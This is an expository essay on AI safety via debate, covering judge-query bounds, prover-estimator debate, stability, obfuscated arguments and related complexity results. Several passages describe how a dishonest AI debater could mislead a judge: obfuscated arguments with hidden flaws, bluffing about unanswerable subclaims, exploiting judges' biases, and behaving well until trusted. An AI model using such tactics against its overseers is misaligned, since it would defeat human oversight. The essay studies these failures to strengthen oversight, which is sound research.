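Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their version of the three moves, the procedure is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple logical rule. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a faulty one. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, this takes

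log₂ *s* + 3

bits. A circuit of a million gates needs 23 bits, of which 20 only tell the judge where to look.

No judge can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. If the judge reads bits at random and accepts an error rate of up to a third, that minimum falls by at most three bits.

The main theorem shows that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the judge consult notes of polynomial length, prepared in advance for questions of the same size. So whenever a debate of polynomial length can settle a question, some debate can settle it while the judge reads very little.

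In the paper's example, a million-bit question requires reading only about 20 bits, however complex the problem. This is slightly too optimistic, because 20 bits is the minimum for a question of that length and the upper bound grows with the size of the circuit. For 10^18 gates, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very few.

All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem. The assumption matters little for a circuit small enough to evaluate gate by gate, since an opponent can find the faulty gate by evaluating the circuit herself. But the results depend on it almost entirely for the hardest problems in PSPACE, where the theorem shows only how little the judge has to read once the opponent has found the flaw. The results also have the judge check a logical rule, and the paper leaves open how many human judgements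 a debate about values would need.

### When people disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for questions on which people often disagree, such as whether a study is flawed. Each question has some probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes, and at each step the claimant states that probability. The two sides then draw the answer at random, so that the claimant can't choose a convenient one. Each side gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a random result even if only one side plays fair. The answer is yes if the result is no greater than the stated probability.

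If the opponent thinks a stated probability is wrong, she stops the debate at that step. The judge then asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with the claimant's figure.

Over a long procedure, many errors too small for anyone to notice can add up to a wrong answer. The protocol therefore requires a stable procedure, and a number *K* measures how stable it is. If the probability of a yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. Averaging many people's answers is stable because a few wrong answers hardly change the average, while checking whether an odd number of people said yes is extremely unstable because one wrong answer reverses the result.

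The honest side wins this version at least 60% of the time, and the two sides can repeat the debate and go by the majority to raise that figure. The number of human judgements again doesn't depend on *T*, but it does depend on *K*. With *d* equal to 150*K*, rounded up, the judge asks for

*r* = 192 *d*² ln 100

judgements and rejects the claimant's figure if it is off by 1/(4*d*) or more.

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. If the claimant says that 75% of people would call a study flawed, the judge must ask people about that one study 19.9 million times, and the share who agree must fall between 74.83% and 75.17%. People could answer every question in the procedure with at most *T* judgements, so the debate saves human effort only if the procedure has more than about 20 million steps.

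These constants are probably far from the best possible. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, in the same proof would cut the number about sixfold, to 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check a variant of the theorem with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those constants if in doubt. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it isn't small.

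It also grows with the square of *K*, which matters for the fragile arguments that Barnes and Christiano worried about, where one bad step can overturn the whole argument. The three-move protocol handles these as easily as any other argument when human judgement is certain, but when judgement is uncertain, their *K* can be close to their number of steps. For example, the formula can require about 20 trillion judgements to check whether an odd number of 1,000 people would say yes, although asking everybody would take only 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard questions this unstable as hardly meaningful.

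### Arguments too long to write

The rule's main drawback is that the claimant has to be able to write the argument. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen considers the complaint that some of an AI system's reasoning may have no version that people can judge. He answers with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard model of a computer can imitate any other computation with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. If human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, a version that people can judge should exist and be only polynomially longer.

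An argument whose length grows only polynomially can still be too long for a person to check. If the length grows as the hundredth power, ten steps for the AI system become 10^100 steps for a person. Brown-Cohen also describes a system that has learned a shortcut from its training data, where the only version people can judge is about as long as the data. The physicist's preference for energy over forces is a shortcut of this kind.

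### Expanding only the disputed step

Brown-Cohen extends the model to cover such shortcuts by adding a second oracle. The human oracle answers questions that people can judge directly. The debaters' oracle answers those and others, such as whether energy is the better method for a given problem. Either oracle can reply "I don't know". Brown-Cohen assumes that people could in principle use a longer series of steps to check each answer the debaters know.

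Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that the debaters can judge, and each breaks down into 1,000 steps that people can judge. The full argument then has a million steps that people can judge. In a recursive debate, the claimant expands only the step that the opponent disputes, so he writes 2,000 steps in total. With four levels, he would write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

Recursion stops working when the claimant asks questions to which the debaters' oracle replies "I don't know". He fills his 1,000 steps with such questions and makes up a yes or no for each, so that exactly one answer is wrong. In the factoring example, the questions are about whether an interval contains a factor. The opponent can't tell which answer to dispute without expanding all 1,000 steps, which brings back the million steps that recursion was meant to avoid. She knows that neither of them can answer such questions,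 but the judge has only her word for it.

### Questions with planted solutions

Brown-Cohen's proposed repair lets the opponent test whether the claimant can answer the kind of question he relies on. The opponent makes up a similar question whose solution she knows and puts it to a fresh copy of the claimant that hasn't seen the debate. In the factoring example, she multiplies two large primes she has chosen and asks whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy says no and the interval contains one of her primes, she can continue the debate on that question and win by producing the prime.

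For this to work, she must be able to produce such questions with their solutions, and the claimant must be unable to tell them from the questions that really come up. If he could tell them apart, he could admit ignorance about hers and keep bluffing about his own.

Someone setting a puzzle can easily plant a solution if she can adjust the puzzle to fit it. If the puzzle is to find a large group of mutual acquaintances in a network, the opponent can pick the group first and then add the missing links between its members. Brown-Cohen's other example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a short string that nobody can predict without running the function. Given a string *x* and a target *y*, the solver must find a string *w* that produces *y* when hashed together with *x*. The opponent chooses *x* and *w* at random, hashes them together, and uses the result as *y*.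 Nobody who sees only *x* and *y* can feasibly tell that she planted the solution.

The method fails if the target is fixed in advance, because a randomly chosen *x* and *w* almost never hit it. The puzzle is then the "proof of work" that Bitcoin miners solve, and the opponent could plant a solution only by solving it herself, which is as hard for her as for the claimant.

Brown-Cohen also tried a restriction that would make planting easy for every puzzle. It requires each type of puzzle to come up about as often as its opposite. The opponent then picks a puzzle and a possible solution at random. If the solution works, she sets that puzzle. Otherwise she sets the opposite one, which the solution does solve. But the opposite of an easy puzzle can be intractable. For example, a computer can easily find a route of at most 100 miles between two towns, but finding one longer than 100 miles that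 never visits the same place twice is NP-hard in general. The restriction would therefore require honest debaters to answer questions that no efficient method can settle.

A reader raised the more basic objection that the claimant could just answer "I don't know." The fresh copy wouldn't know the factors of the new number and could admit this, while the original kept claiming to know about RSA-2048. Under the proposed rules, the opponent would then have to return to choosing a step from the claimant's argument, no better off than before.

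If the judge treated a claimant's repeated admissions of ignorance as evidence against him, a dishonest opponent could defeat an honest claimant by planting questions harder than any in the claimant's argument. To prevent this, the judge would need some guarantee that the planted questions and the real ones are about equally hard. According to the reply to the reader, nobody on the project knew how to state such a guarantee in a useful form, but a different protocol had better properties. The following year, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol based on probability estimates.

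### Showing that an argument can be checked without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and that nobody can rely on this. In one of their protocols, the claimant carries out the procedure and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full record of questions and answers. The fingerprint prevents him from changing the record later. He then gives a short proof that the answers in the record lead to his conclusion. The judge then picks a few entries at random, and the claimant reveals them for checking.

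This method works if the conclusion would still hold after changes to some fraction ε of the answers, and the number of checks it takes is proportional to 1/ε. It uses the random checking that Barnes and Christiano thought adequate for robust arguments, but the judge never has to handle the full argument. The guarantee covers only claimants with limited computing power, though a slower protocol covers all claimants.

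For fragile arguments, there is no general method of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that when a procedure relies on an oracle such as human judgement, a single claimant can't always convince a judge of its result efficiently. If the conclusion depends on each of a million unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could often make a procedure robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against honest mistakes but very little against a dishonest claimant. If a procedure puts a million questions to five people each, the claimant can reverse one majority by misreporting three of the five million answers, and a random check will almost certainly miss them.

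Their other protocol does work for fragile arguments, but only if the oracle's answers all come from a polynomial of low degree. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. If the claimant gets even one answer wrong, his polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a single random check will probably expose him without anyone having to find the original flaw.

Any database can be encoded in this form. The judge then needs a trustworthy source for the correct value at the random point, which usually lies between the original entries. For human judgement, such a point doesn't correspond to any question a person could be asked.

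## The view that the opponent need only estimate where the flaw may lie

If exactly one of the 3,000 entries in the treasurer's accounts is wrong and the woman who runs the bar has no idea which, she can still accurately give each entry a one in 3,000 chance of being the bad one. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to do any better than that. She gives a probability for each subclaim, and the claimant then has to show where her probabilities are wrong. If he can't, his argument earns him almost no reward, even though she never found the flaw.

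Brown-Cohen and colleagues first described this protocol in the June 2025 preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. Most of the published discussion is about the 2025 version, and some of it no longer applies.

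### One round

Before the first round, the claimant answers the question and the opponent says how probable she thinks a "yes" is. A random draw then gives "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise, and she pays the claimant a small amount if the draw matches his answer.

Suppose the claim is that a village grew between 1801 and 1851, and the opponent has put its probability at 20%. A round then goes like this:

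1. The claimant bets that 20% is too low. He could also have said that it was too high or about right.
2. He breaks the claim into three subclaims: the village gained houses, the church baptised more children, and more people paid the poor rate. Both sides accept a rule for combining them, which here is that the village grew if at least two of the three are true.
3. The opponent gives a probability for each subclaim. She may let it depend on the answers to the earlier ones, but here she says 50% each time.
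4. Random draws turn her probabilities into a yes or a no for each subclaim, and the rule turns these into a verdict on the village.
5. If the verdict is yes, the claimant receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it is no, he pays 0.2. Both amounts are multiplied by a weight that grows from round to round.
6. The claimant picks one subclaim, and it becomes the claim for the next round, with her 50% attached.

The opponent's answers imply a 50% chance that the village grew, so the claimant receives 0.8 half the time and pays 0.2 half the time. His average gain is 0.3, the difference between that 50% and the 20% she gave before. A bet makes money on average only if she has contradicted herself in the direction he named. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the draws, so the bet makes money if she was wrong.

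In the 2018 form of recursive debate, the opponent picked the subclaim and had to know where the flaw was. Here the claimant picks the subclaim, so he has to know where the opponent's probabilities are wrong.

### When nobody knows where the flaw is

If an argument has 1,000 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which, the opponent says that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being false. The claimant picks one and bets that she was too doubtful. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the subclaim is true and he gains 0.001, and in the remaining case it is false and he loses 0.999. His expected gain is zero, as it would be if he bet the other way. With *q* subclaims she answers 1/*q*, and his expected gain is still zero. If he breaks the chosen subclaim into another 1,000 and again doesn't know where the flaw might be, she gives each of those a one in a million chance of being false.

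Her answers also have to fit what she said about the main claim, which she knows is false. If she treated the subclaims as independent, a doubt of 0.1% about each would leave a 37% chance that all 1,000 were true, and the claimant could exploit the contradiction. She is allowed to let each answer depend on the earlier ones, so she does. Once one subclaim has been drawn as false, she gives all the rest a 100% chance of being true. If the first 999 have been drawn as true, she gives the last one a zero chance. Exactly one subclaim is then always false, so the verdict on the main claim is always "false", as she said it would be. She can do the same with the intervals in the factoring example, because the claimant can't factor the number either.

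The opponent can win with probabilities that are wrong about every subclaim. Similarly, someone who gives each card in a shuffled, face-down pack a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades is wrong about every card, since each one either is the ace or isn't. Yet nobody who hasn't seen the faces can make money by betting against those odds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such probabilities indistinguishable from the truth. Any test the claimant is able to compute will give nearly the same result, on average over the questions, for the true answers as for answers drawn at random from the opponent's probabilities. Each bet in the debate is such a test, so none can earn him more than a very small amount.

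The proof that an opponent can always find such probabilities has her start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely, then correct that guess. If the claimant has a bet that makes money against her, she shifts her probabilities to take the profit away, then looks for another such bet. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits how many corrections she needs. Each correction uses a bet that the claimant could have made, so her work depends on how much computing he does, not on how hard the subclaims are.

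As Brown-Cohen and colleagues state, nobody can carry out this procedure, because checking whether a bet makes money requires the true answers. The proof shows that an opponent of a certain size exists, but training would have to find her another way.

### What the two theorems say

Let *d* be the number of times the claimant breaks a claim down, and let ρ (rho), which is at least 1, measure how sensitive his decompositions are. A low ρ means they are stable.

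Completeness concerns an honest claimant who can correctly answer every subclaim he uses. Against any opponent, however powerful, his average payoff is at least

1 / ρ^(*d*+1)

Soundness concerns any claimant at all. Whatever his strategy, there is an opponent who keeps his average payoff below

Pr[his answer is correct] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

Here η (eta) is an allowance that the opponent can make as small as she likes by doing more work. The payoff in the completeness formula is an average over the random draws on one question, and the theorem allows the claimant's decomposition to fail on a small share of questions. The payoff in the soundness formula is an average over both the random draws and the questions.

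With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest claimant gets at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. This figure and those derived from it are calculated from the theorems. A claimant who answers 20% of the questions wrongly gets at most 0.8/256, or about 0.0031, plus η. The honest claimant therefore gets more as long as η is below the difference, 1/1,280.

The opponent's strategy in the soundness theorem depends on the claimant's, so the claimant has to choose first. Game theorists call the outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. To imitate this order in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the opponent several times for each update to the claimant.

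Soundness holds even if the claimant's decomposition is very sensitive and nobody can answer his subclaims. Only completeness requires stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that stability matters for the protocol's usefulness but not for its safety, because the protocol rejects arguments that lack it.

### Stability

A decomposition is ρ-stable if changing the subclaims' correct probabilities by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε.

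In the earlier example, a claim needs the support of most of the 99 studies in a field. If 66 of them support it, at least 17 of those would have to be bad to overturn the majority. An opponent who gives each of the 66 a 1% chance of being bad expects 0.66 bad studies on average, so the probability that 17 or more are bad is at most 0.66/17, or about 3.9%. A 1% doubt about each study therefore produces at most a 3.9% doubt about the claim. For a two-thirds majority in general, Li and colleagues give ρ = 4.

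This is what protects an honest claimant. Suppose the opponent flatly denies a true claim, so that her error is 100 percentage points. If ρ is 4, she must be at least 25 points out on some subclaim, or she will contradict herself. The claimant picks that subclaim. She must then be at least 6.25 points out on one of the subclaims below it, and so on until the judge rules. The weights rise by a factor of four each time to make up for the shrinking errors:

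| Stage | Smallest error she can still have | Weight | What the error costs her if she gives it up here |
|---|---|---|---|
| first round | 100 points | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| second round | 25 points | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| third round | 6.25 points | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| judge's ruling | about 1.56 points | 1 | 1/64 |

The lie saved her at most 1/256 in the draw before the first round, so she ends up worse off whenever she abandons it.

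A conjunction, which is true only if all its parts are true, behaves differently. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, and the opponent says that exactly one is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. Her estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, but it makes her certain that the conclusion is false. So ρ is 100 here, and for a conjunction of *q* subclaims it is *q*. An honest opponent would give the same answer to an obfuscated argument with 100 steps. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, and it gives the honest claimant almost nothing.

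With ten subclaims at each of three levels, the honest claimant's guaranteed payoff falls to 1/10,000. The full tree has only 1,000 leaves, so an opponent who picked at random in ordinary recursive debate would find a single flaw in one of every 1,000 debates on average. The protocol therefore has no advantage over random search for conjunctions.

The example of the majority of studies also shows what was wrong with the 2025 definition, which considered only estimates in which each probability stays within ε of the correct answer whatever the earlier answers were. If the opponent gives each of the 66 studies a 1% chance of being bad, whatever the earlier answers were, the chance that 17 are bad at once is below one in 10^18, and the majority looks almost perfectly stable. But she can also estimate a 3.9% chance that 17 studies, picked at random from the 66, are all bad. Each study still has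 a 1% chance of being bad overall, although she becomes much more pessimistic about the rest once a few have turned out badly. The corrected definition covers this estimate because it limits only the overall probability of each subclaim.

### What the opponent has to compute

The soundness theorem also limits the size of the opponent's strategy. It is proportional to at most

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

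steps, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, and any step may consult the claimant's own strategy. The exponential factor comes from the way she answers. She has to state a probability for every combination of true and false among the *q* subclaims, and there are 2^*q* combinations.

For *q* = 5, the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*) is 163,840. With *d* = 3 and η = 1/1,280, the value needed above to discourage a claimant who is wrong 20% of the time, the whole expression comes to about 2.4 trillion times *n*. This figure is calculated from the theorem and leaves out a constant that the theorem doesn't state. It is also an upper limit, so a much smaller opponent may be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe her effort as comparable to the claimant's, which is true only in the complexity theorist's sense that her effort doesn't explode when the subclaims are intractable.

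For the 99 studies, the factor is about 10^91, so the theorem offers no practical opponent for a claim that rests directly on 99 subclaims. It suits narrow, deep arguments. If every claim rests on a majority of five subclaims and four of the five are true, ρ is 2. After ten rounds the tree has nearly ten million leaves, but the honest claimant's guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048. The payoff shrinks much more slowly than the tree grows, provided he can find this much spare support for every claim at every level.

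Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training produces the behaviour the theory predicts. They used multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and larger commercial models acted as the judge. In each of up to 100 iterations, they trained the opponent to give probabilities closer to the judge's rulings, and in every fifth they also trained the claimant to earn higher rewards. They report that debate consistently failed to bring out truthful reasoning. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the opponent's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

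Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the equilibrium and the way gradient training moves towards it, and say that the experiment's small scale isn't the whole explanation. The small scale may well be most of the explanation, though. Before training, the opponent sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and some debates received a perfect error score of zero because there was nothing to score. Guan and Hou also say that anybody with basic reading skills could answer the questions from the passage. The experiment is a warning that the protocol is hard to train, but it provides little evidence of how a capable opponent would handle a flaw that nobody can locate.

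### Choosing a subclaim at random

In October 2026, the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. It works for the same stable problems, but the opponent doesn't estimate anything. In the version by Li and colleagues, the claimant breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that this decomposition is too sensitive, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it.

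If he falsely claims that 66 of the 99 studies are favourable, her chance of picking a bad one from those 66 is about one in four. When subclaims are combined in other ways, she can calculate how often to pick each one so that her chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, her chance of leading the judge to a false statement is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 191 independent debates give her a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the full three-level tree would have 970,299 leaves.

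This avoids several weaknesses of the earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate. The opponent can follow one fixed strategy whatever the claimant does, whereas in the earlier protocol her winning strategy depends on his, possibly in a complicated way. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. In the earlier protocol it holds only on average, so a claimant who is right on most questions might still have a false answer accepted on a particular one. The opponent can also handle a majority of 99 studies, because she only has to pick one.

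Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If human judgement is treated as a black box, as in all earlier theory of debate, any protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^*d* questions to have a reasonable chance of finding a false subclaim. For conjunctions, this is *q*^*d*, the size of the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano had already accepted that random checks are enough for robust arguments. The new protocol extends such checks to arguments with many levels, but the lower bound implies that fragile arguments will remain impractical to check unless a protocol can use some knowledge of how judgements are related.

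### Whether this solves the original problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work had impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected them to change it, but the July 2026 version still has the same title.

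Jacob Pfau, a researcher who worked on the UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch, asked her why and suggested two possible reasons. She might have already known that obfuscated arguments only threaten completeness, in which case the result should still be news to most people who knew about the problem. Or she might have thought the proof that a small enough opponent exists was too weak to matter in practice.

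Barnes chose the first reason. She said she had always seen this as a completeness problem, and that the question in the 2020 post was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

She seems to be right on this point, and the correction hasn't changed that. Prover-estimator debate gives almost no reward for the long, fragile physics arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, even if every step is correct. A judge who refused all fragile arguments would also avoid being deceived by them. The protocol adds a way to judge stable arguments with many levels without reading them in full, while ensuring that the claimant gains nothing by switching to a fragile one, which the 2018 protocol couldn't do.

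Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had written that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Whether the rejected arguments matter depends on that, and on how one weighs losing true conclusions against accepting false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two reasons to expect the loss to be tolerable. One is that the claimant needs only one stable decomposition, however many fragile ones he could have used, and training rewards him for finding it. For example, a programmer who wants a reviewer to accept a large code change can supply overlapping tests, so that the code is probably correct even if the reviewer has doubts about each test. Barnes thought something similar might apply to her experiments, where the honest debaters could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence.

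Their other reason is that people should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. This is convincing for a claim about a body of research, but less so for a mathematical proof or a piece of software, where every step may be necessary and a competent person could be almost certain of each one. Barnes also thought it was easy to find things that debaters know but can't support with a short and stable argument. Her example, taken from Christiano, was translation by a system that has never seen translated text.

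To test another kind of knowledge, Pfau proposed a debate in which both debaters have read a textbook proof of theorem X and the judge hasn't. They argue about whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

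Another of Barnes's comments applies only to the 2025 version. She noted that its definition required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in any subclaim, which ruled out proofs and every other argument in which errors can build up. The corrected definition allows these arguments but gives them a large ρ, which reduces the claimant's reward. A conjunction of two subclaims has a ρ of only 2, so the claimant can still earn a worthwhile reward for a short proof, but not for a long one.

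In the same discussion, Irving explained why the claimant must also be able to answer his own subclaims. Without that requirement, a claimant could rewrite any problem as a polynomial, much as Chen and colleagues do in their opponent-free method. He could then produce as much independent evidence as he liked. The argument would be stable, but it would consist of questions that neither debater could answer.

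Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, perhaps because her own recipe for making them fails under modest assumptions about what debaters know. She also hoped that somebody might design a protocol that can detect when debaters understand a subject well enough to tell which part of an argument would contain any flaw. A mathematician, for example, often knows at once whether a proposed lemma is plausible, and so can go straight to the bad part of a false proof. A protocol that could rely on this kind of knowledge could accept some long and fragile arguments, but it would have to use the sort of structure that Li and colleagues leave out when they treat judgement as a black box.

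### What the opponent knows

A reader asked what happens if the claimant knows where the flaw is and the opponent doesn't. The protocol then fails badly, because the claimant can gain by exposing the flaw in his own argument. Suppose he planted the false subclaim in the earlier argument with 1,000 subclaims. The opponent gives that subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. The claimant picks it, bets that she is too confident, and gains 0.999 when the judge rules that it is false.

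Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. The proof uses this assumption when the opponent consults the claimant's strategy. She could ask a copy of him which subclaim he would pick, and adjust her probability before he picks it. Irving thought that a claimant shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar opponent who could also see his thoughts or his context, but that a stronger or very different claimant could. The July 2026 theorems also depend on this assumption.

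### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 version added a theorem that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each judgement in the original argument. The claimant replaces each judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, so a few bad pieces don't matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that asking for more judgements is not enough to confirm that the evidence is independent.

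A post from August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens if the evidence isn't independent. Its writer says that no specialist has checked it, but the central example is sound. Suppose each of eleven pieces of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty source and are wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces doesn't help. Checking any single piece would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

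Even weak correlations between pieces of evidence limit the value of a vote over them. If any two pieces have a correlation of 0.01, the vote has no more value than a vote over 100 independent pieces, however many the claimant supplies.

The shared failure that the post calls the worst case is not quite the worst. If the pieces failed together in groups of six, chosen at random each time, each of the eleven could still be wrong 10% of the time, but the majority would be wrong about 18% of the time. The corrected definition of stability gives the same figure, because ρ for a majority vote over eleven true subclaims is 11/6, and 11/6 of 10% is about 18%. That definition already allows for errors that are linked in the most damaging way, so correlation can't make a decomposition less stable than its ρ indicates. The post's objection to stability therefore applies only to the 2025 theorem.

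It still applies as an objection to trusting the result. If all 66 favourable studies used the same faulty instrument and the judge doesn't know about the fault, he will approve every one that reaches him. The opponent gains nothing by giving the studies low probabilities, or by picking one at random, because both protocols treat the judge's ruling as the truth. The post suggests using past debates to estimate how often pieces of evidence fail together, and distrusting a majority vote if the estimate is too high. But that requires a long record of debates in which somebody eventually learned the right answers, and a patient claimant could behave well until he had built up such a record.

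Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised the same difficulty about human judges. If judges tend to rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable, the claimant can exploit this when wording the subclaims. The opponent can predict the biased ruling and give that as her probability, but the judge's biases may be inconsistent, in which case the claimant can catch her either contradicting herself or disagreeing with the judge. Irving called systematic error a big issue. It can corrupt even a debate in which the judge rules on every branch, though he thought a better protocol might handle some kinds of it.

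## Is deciding which arguments stand hard in the same way?

An opponent who faces an obfuscated argument can't find the attack that would defeat it. In a Dung framework, every attack is already given, but working out which arguments stand can still be intractable, except in certain easy kinds of framework. If the two difficulties were the same, designers of debate protocols could avoid obfuscation by restricting debaters to those easy kinds.

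### Grounded, preferred and stable extensions

A set of arguments is admissible if it has no internal attacks and counters every attack from outside. A framework can have many admissible sets, and the empty set is always one. Theorists therefore add further rules, called semantics, and a set that satisfies one of these rules is called an extension.

- The grounded extension comes from accepting every argument that nothing attacks, discarding whatever those arguments attack, accepting every argument whose attackers have now all gone, and so on until nothing changes.
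- A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a set whose members don't attack each other but do attack every argument outside the set.

Suppose someone has stolen the club's cash box, and the members outside the building have four arguments:

- (a) Ann saw the thief run out of the front door, so Ben is mistaken.
- (b) Ben saw the thief run out of the back door, so Ann is mistaken.
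- (c) The thief is still inside.
- (d) It is safe to go in.

Here *a* and *b* attack each other, both attack *c*, and *c* attacks *d*. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}, are both stable. Stable extensions don't always exist, though. For example, if three witnesses stand in a circle and each calls the next a liar, there is no stable extension, and the only preferred extension is the empty set.

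When a framework has several extensions, a judge can require credulous acceptance, which means an argument is in at least one extension, or the stricter skeptical acceptance, which means it is in all of them. Under the preferred rule, *a* passes only the credulous test, while *d* passes both, because it is safe to go in, whichever witness is right. The grounded rule is stricter and doesn't accept *d*.

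### How hard each question is

The grounded extension is quick to compute. Each pass settles at least one more argument or ends the process, so a framework with 1,000 arguments needs about 1,000 passes at most. The other rules have no such shortcut. The obvious method is to check every possible set of arguments, and a framework with 1,000 arguments has about 10^301 possible sets.

The table gives the standard results for finite frameworks, most of which Ordyniak and Szeider list. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

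| Rule | Is the argument in at least one extension? | Is it in all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| grounded | polynomial time | the same question, since there is only one |
| preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Π₂ᴾ is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how many rounds a debate about them would need. The first level, which includes NP, allows one statement, and the second adds a reply. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every reply?", and Π₂ᴾ contains those of the form "does every statement have a reply?"

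Skeptical acceptance under the preferred rule has the second form. An argument is in every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set is a subset of an admissible set that contains the argument. One player names an admissible set, and the other has to extend it to an admissible set that includes the argument. Specialists expect the second level to be harder than NP, but nobody has proved it.

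### Turning a formula into a dispute

The usual proof that credulous acceptance is NP-hard starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Fichte, Hecher and Meier (2018) sketch the proof in *Counting Complexity for Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* and credit the construction to Dunne and Bench-Capon.

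Suppose at least one of Ann and Ben has to go to a meeting, and at least one has to stay and run the bar. Let *x* mean that Ann goes and *y* that Ben goes. The formula has two clauses, and a plan must satisfy both:

(*x* or *y*) and (not-*x* or not-*y*)

The framework has two opposing arguments for each person, an objection for each clause, and a target *t*, which is the claim that some plan works.

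| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| *x*: Ann goes | not-*x*, C1 |
| not-*x*: Ann stays | *x*, C2 |
| *y*: Ben goes | not-*y*, C1 |
| not-*y*: Ben stays | *y*, C2 |
| C1: nobody is going | *t* |
| C2: nobody is staying | *t* |
| *t*: the plan works | nothing |

Any admissible set that contains *t* has to attack both objections. The set {*x*, not-*y*, *t*} does, since *x* attacks C1 and not-*y* attacks C2. The set also attacks not-*x* and *y*, the only other arguments that attack its members. If both people go, nothing in the set attacks C2, so *t* has no defence against it.

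There are four preferred extensions, one for each plan. Two contain *t*, one contains C1 and one contains C2, so *t* passes the credulous test and fails the skeptical one. All four are also stable, and the number of stable extensions containing *t* equals the number of plans that work. Fichte and colleagues use this property to show that counting extensions is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

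The same translation works for any formula made of clauses. A formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses becomes a framework of 2*n* + *m* + 1 arguments, in which *t* passes the credulous test exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding credulous acceptance would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability and every other problem in NP.

### Proving that an argument fails

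A claimant can show that *t* passes the credulous test by naming one admissible set containing *t*, which the judge can check quickly, but to show that *t* fails he has to rule out every such set. If the club learns that Ann and Ben always travel together, which adds two more clauses, none of the four plans works, and the members can see this by trying each one. With 300 people there would be about 2 × 10^90 plans to try. Unless NP equals coNP, which few specialists believe, some failures have no short proof.

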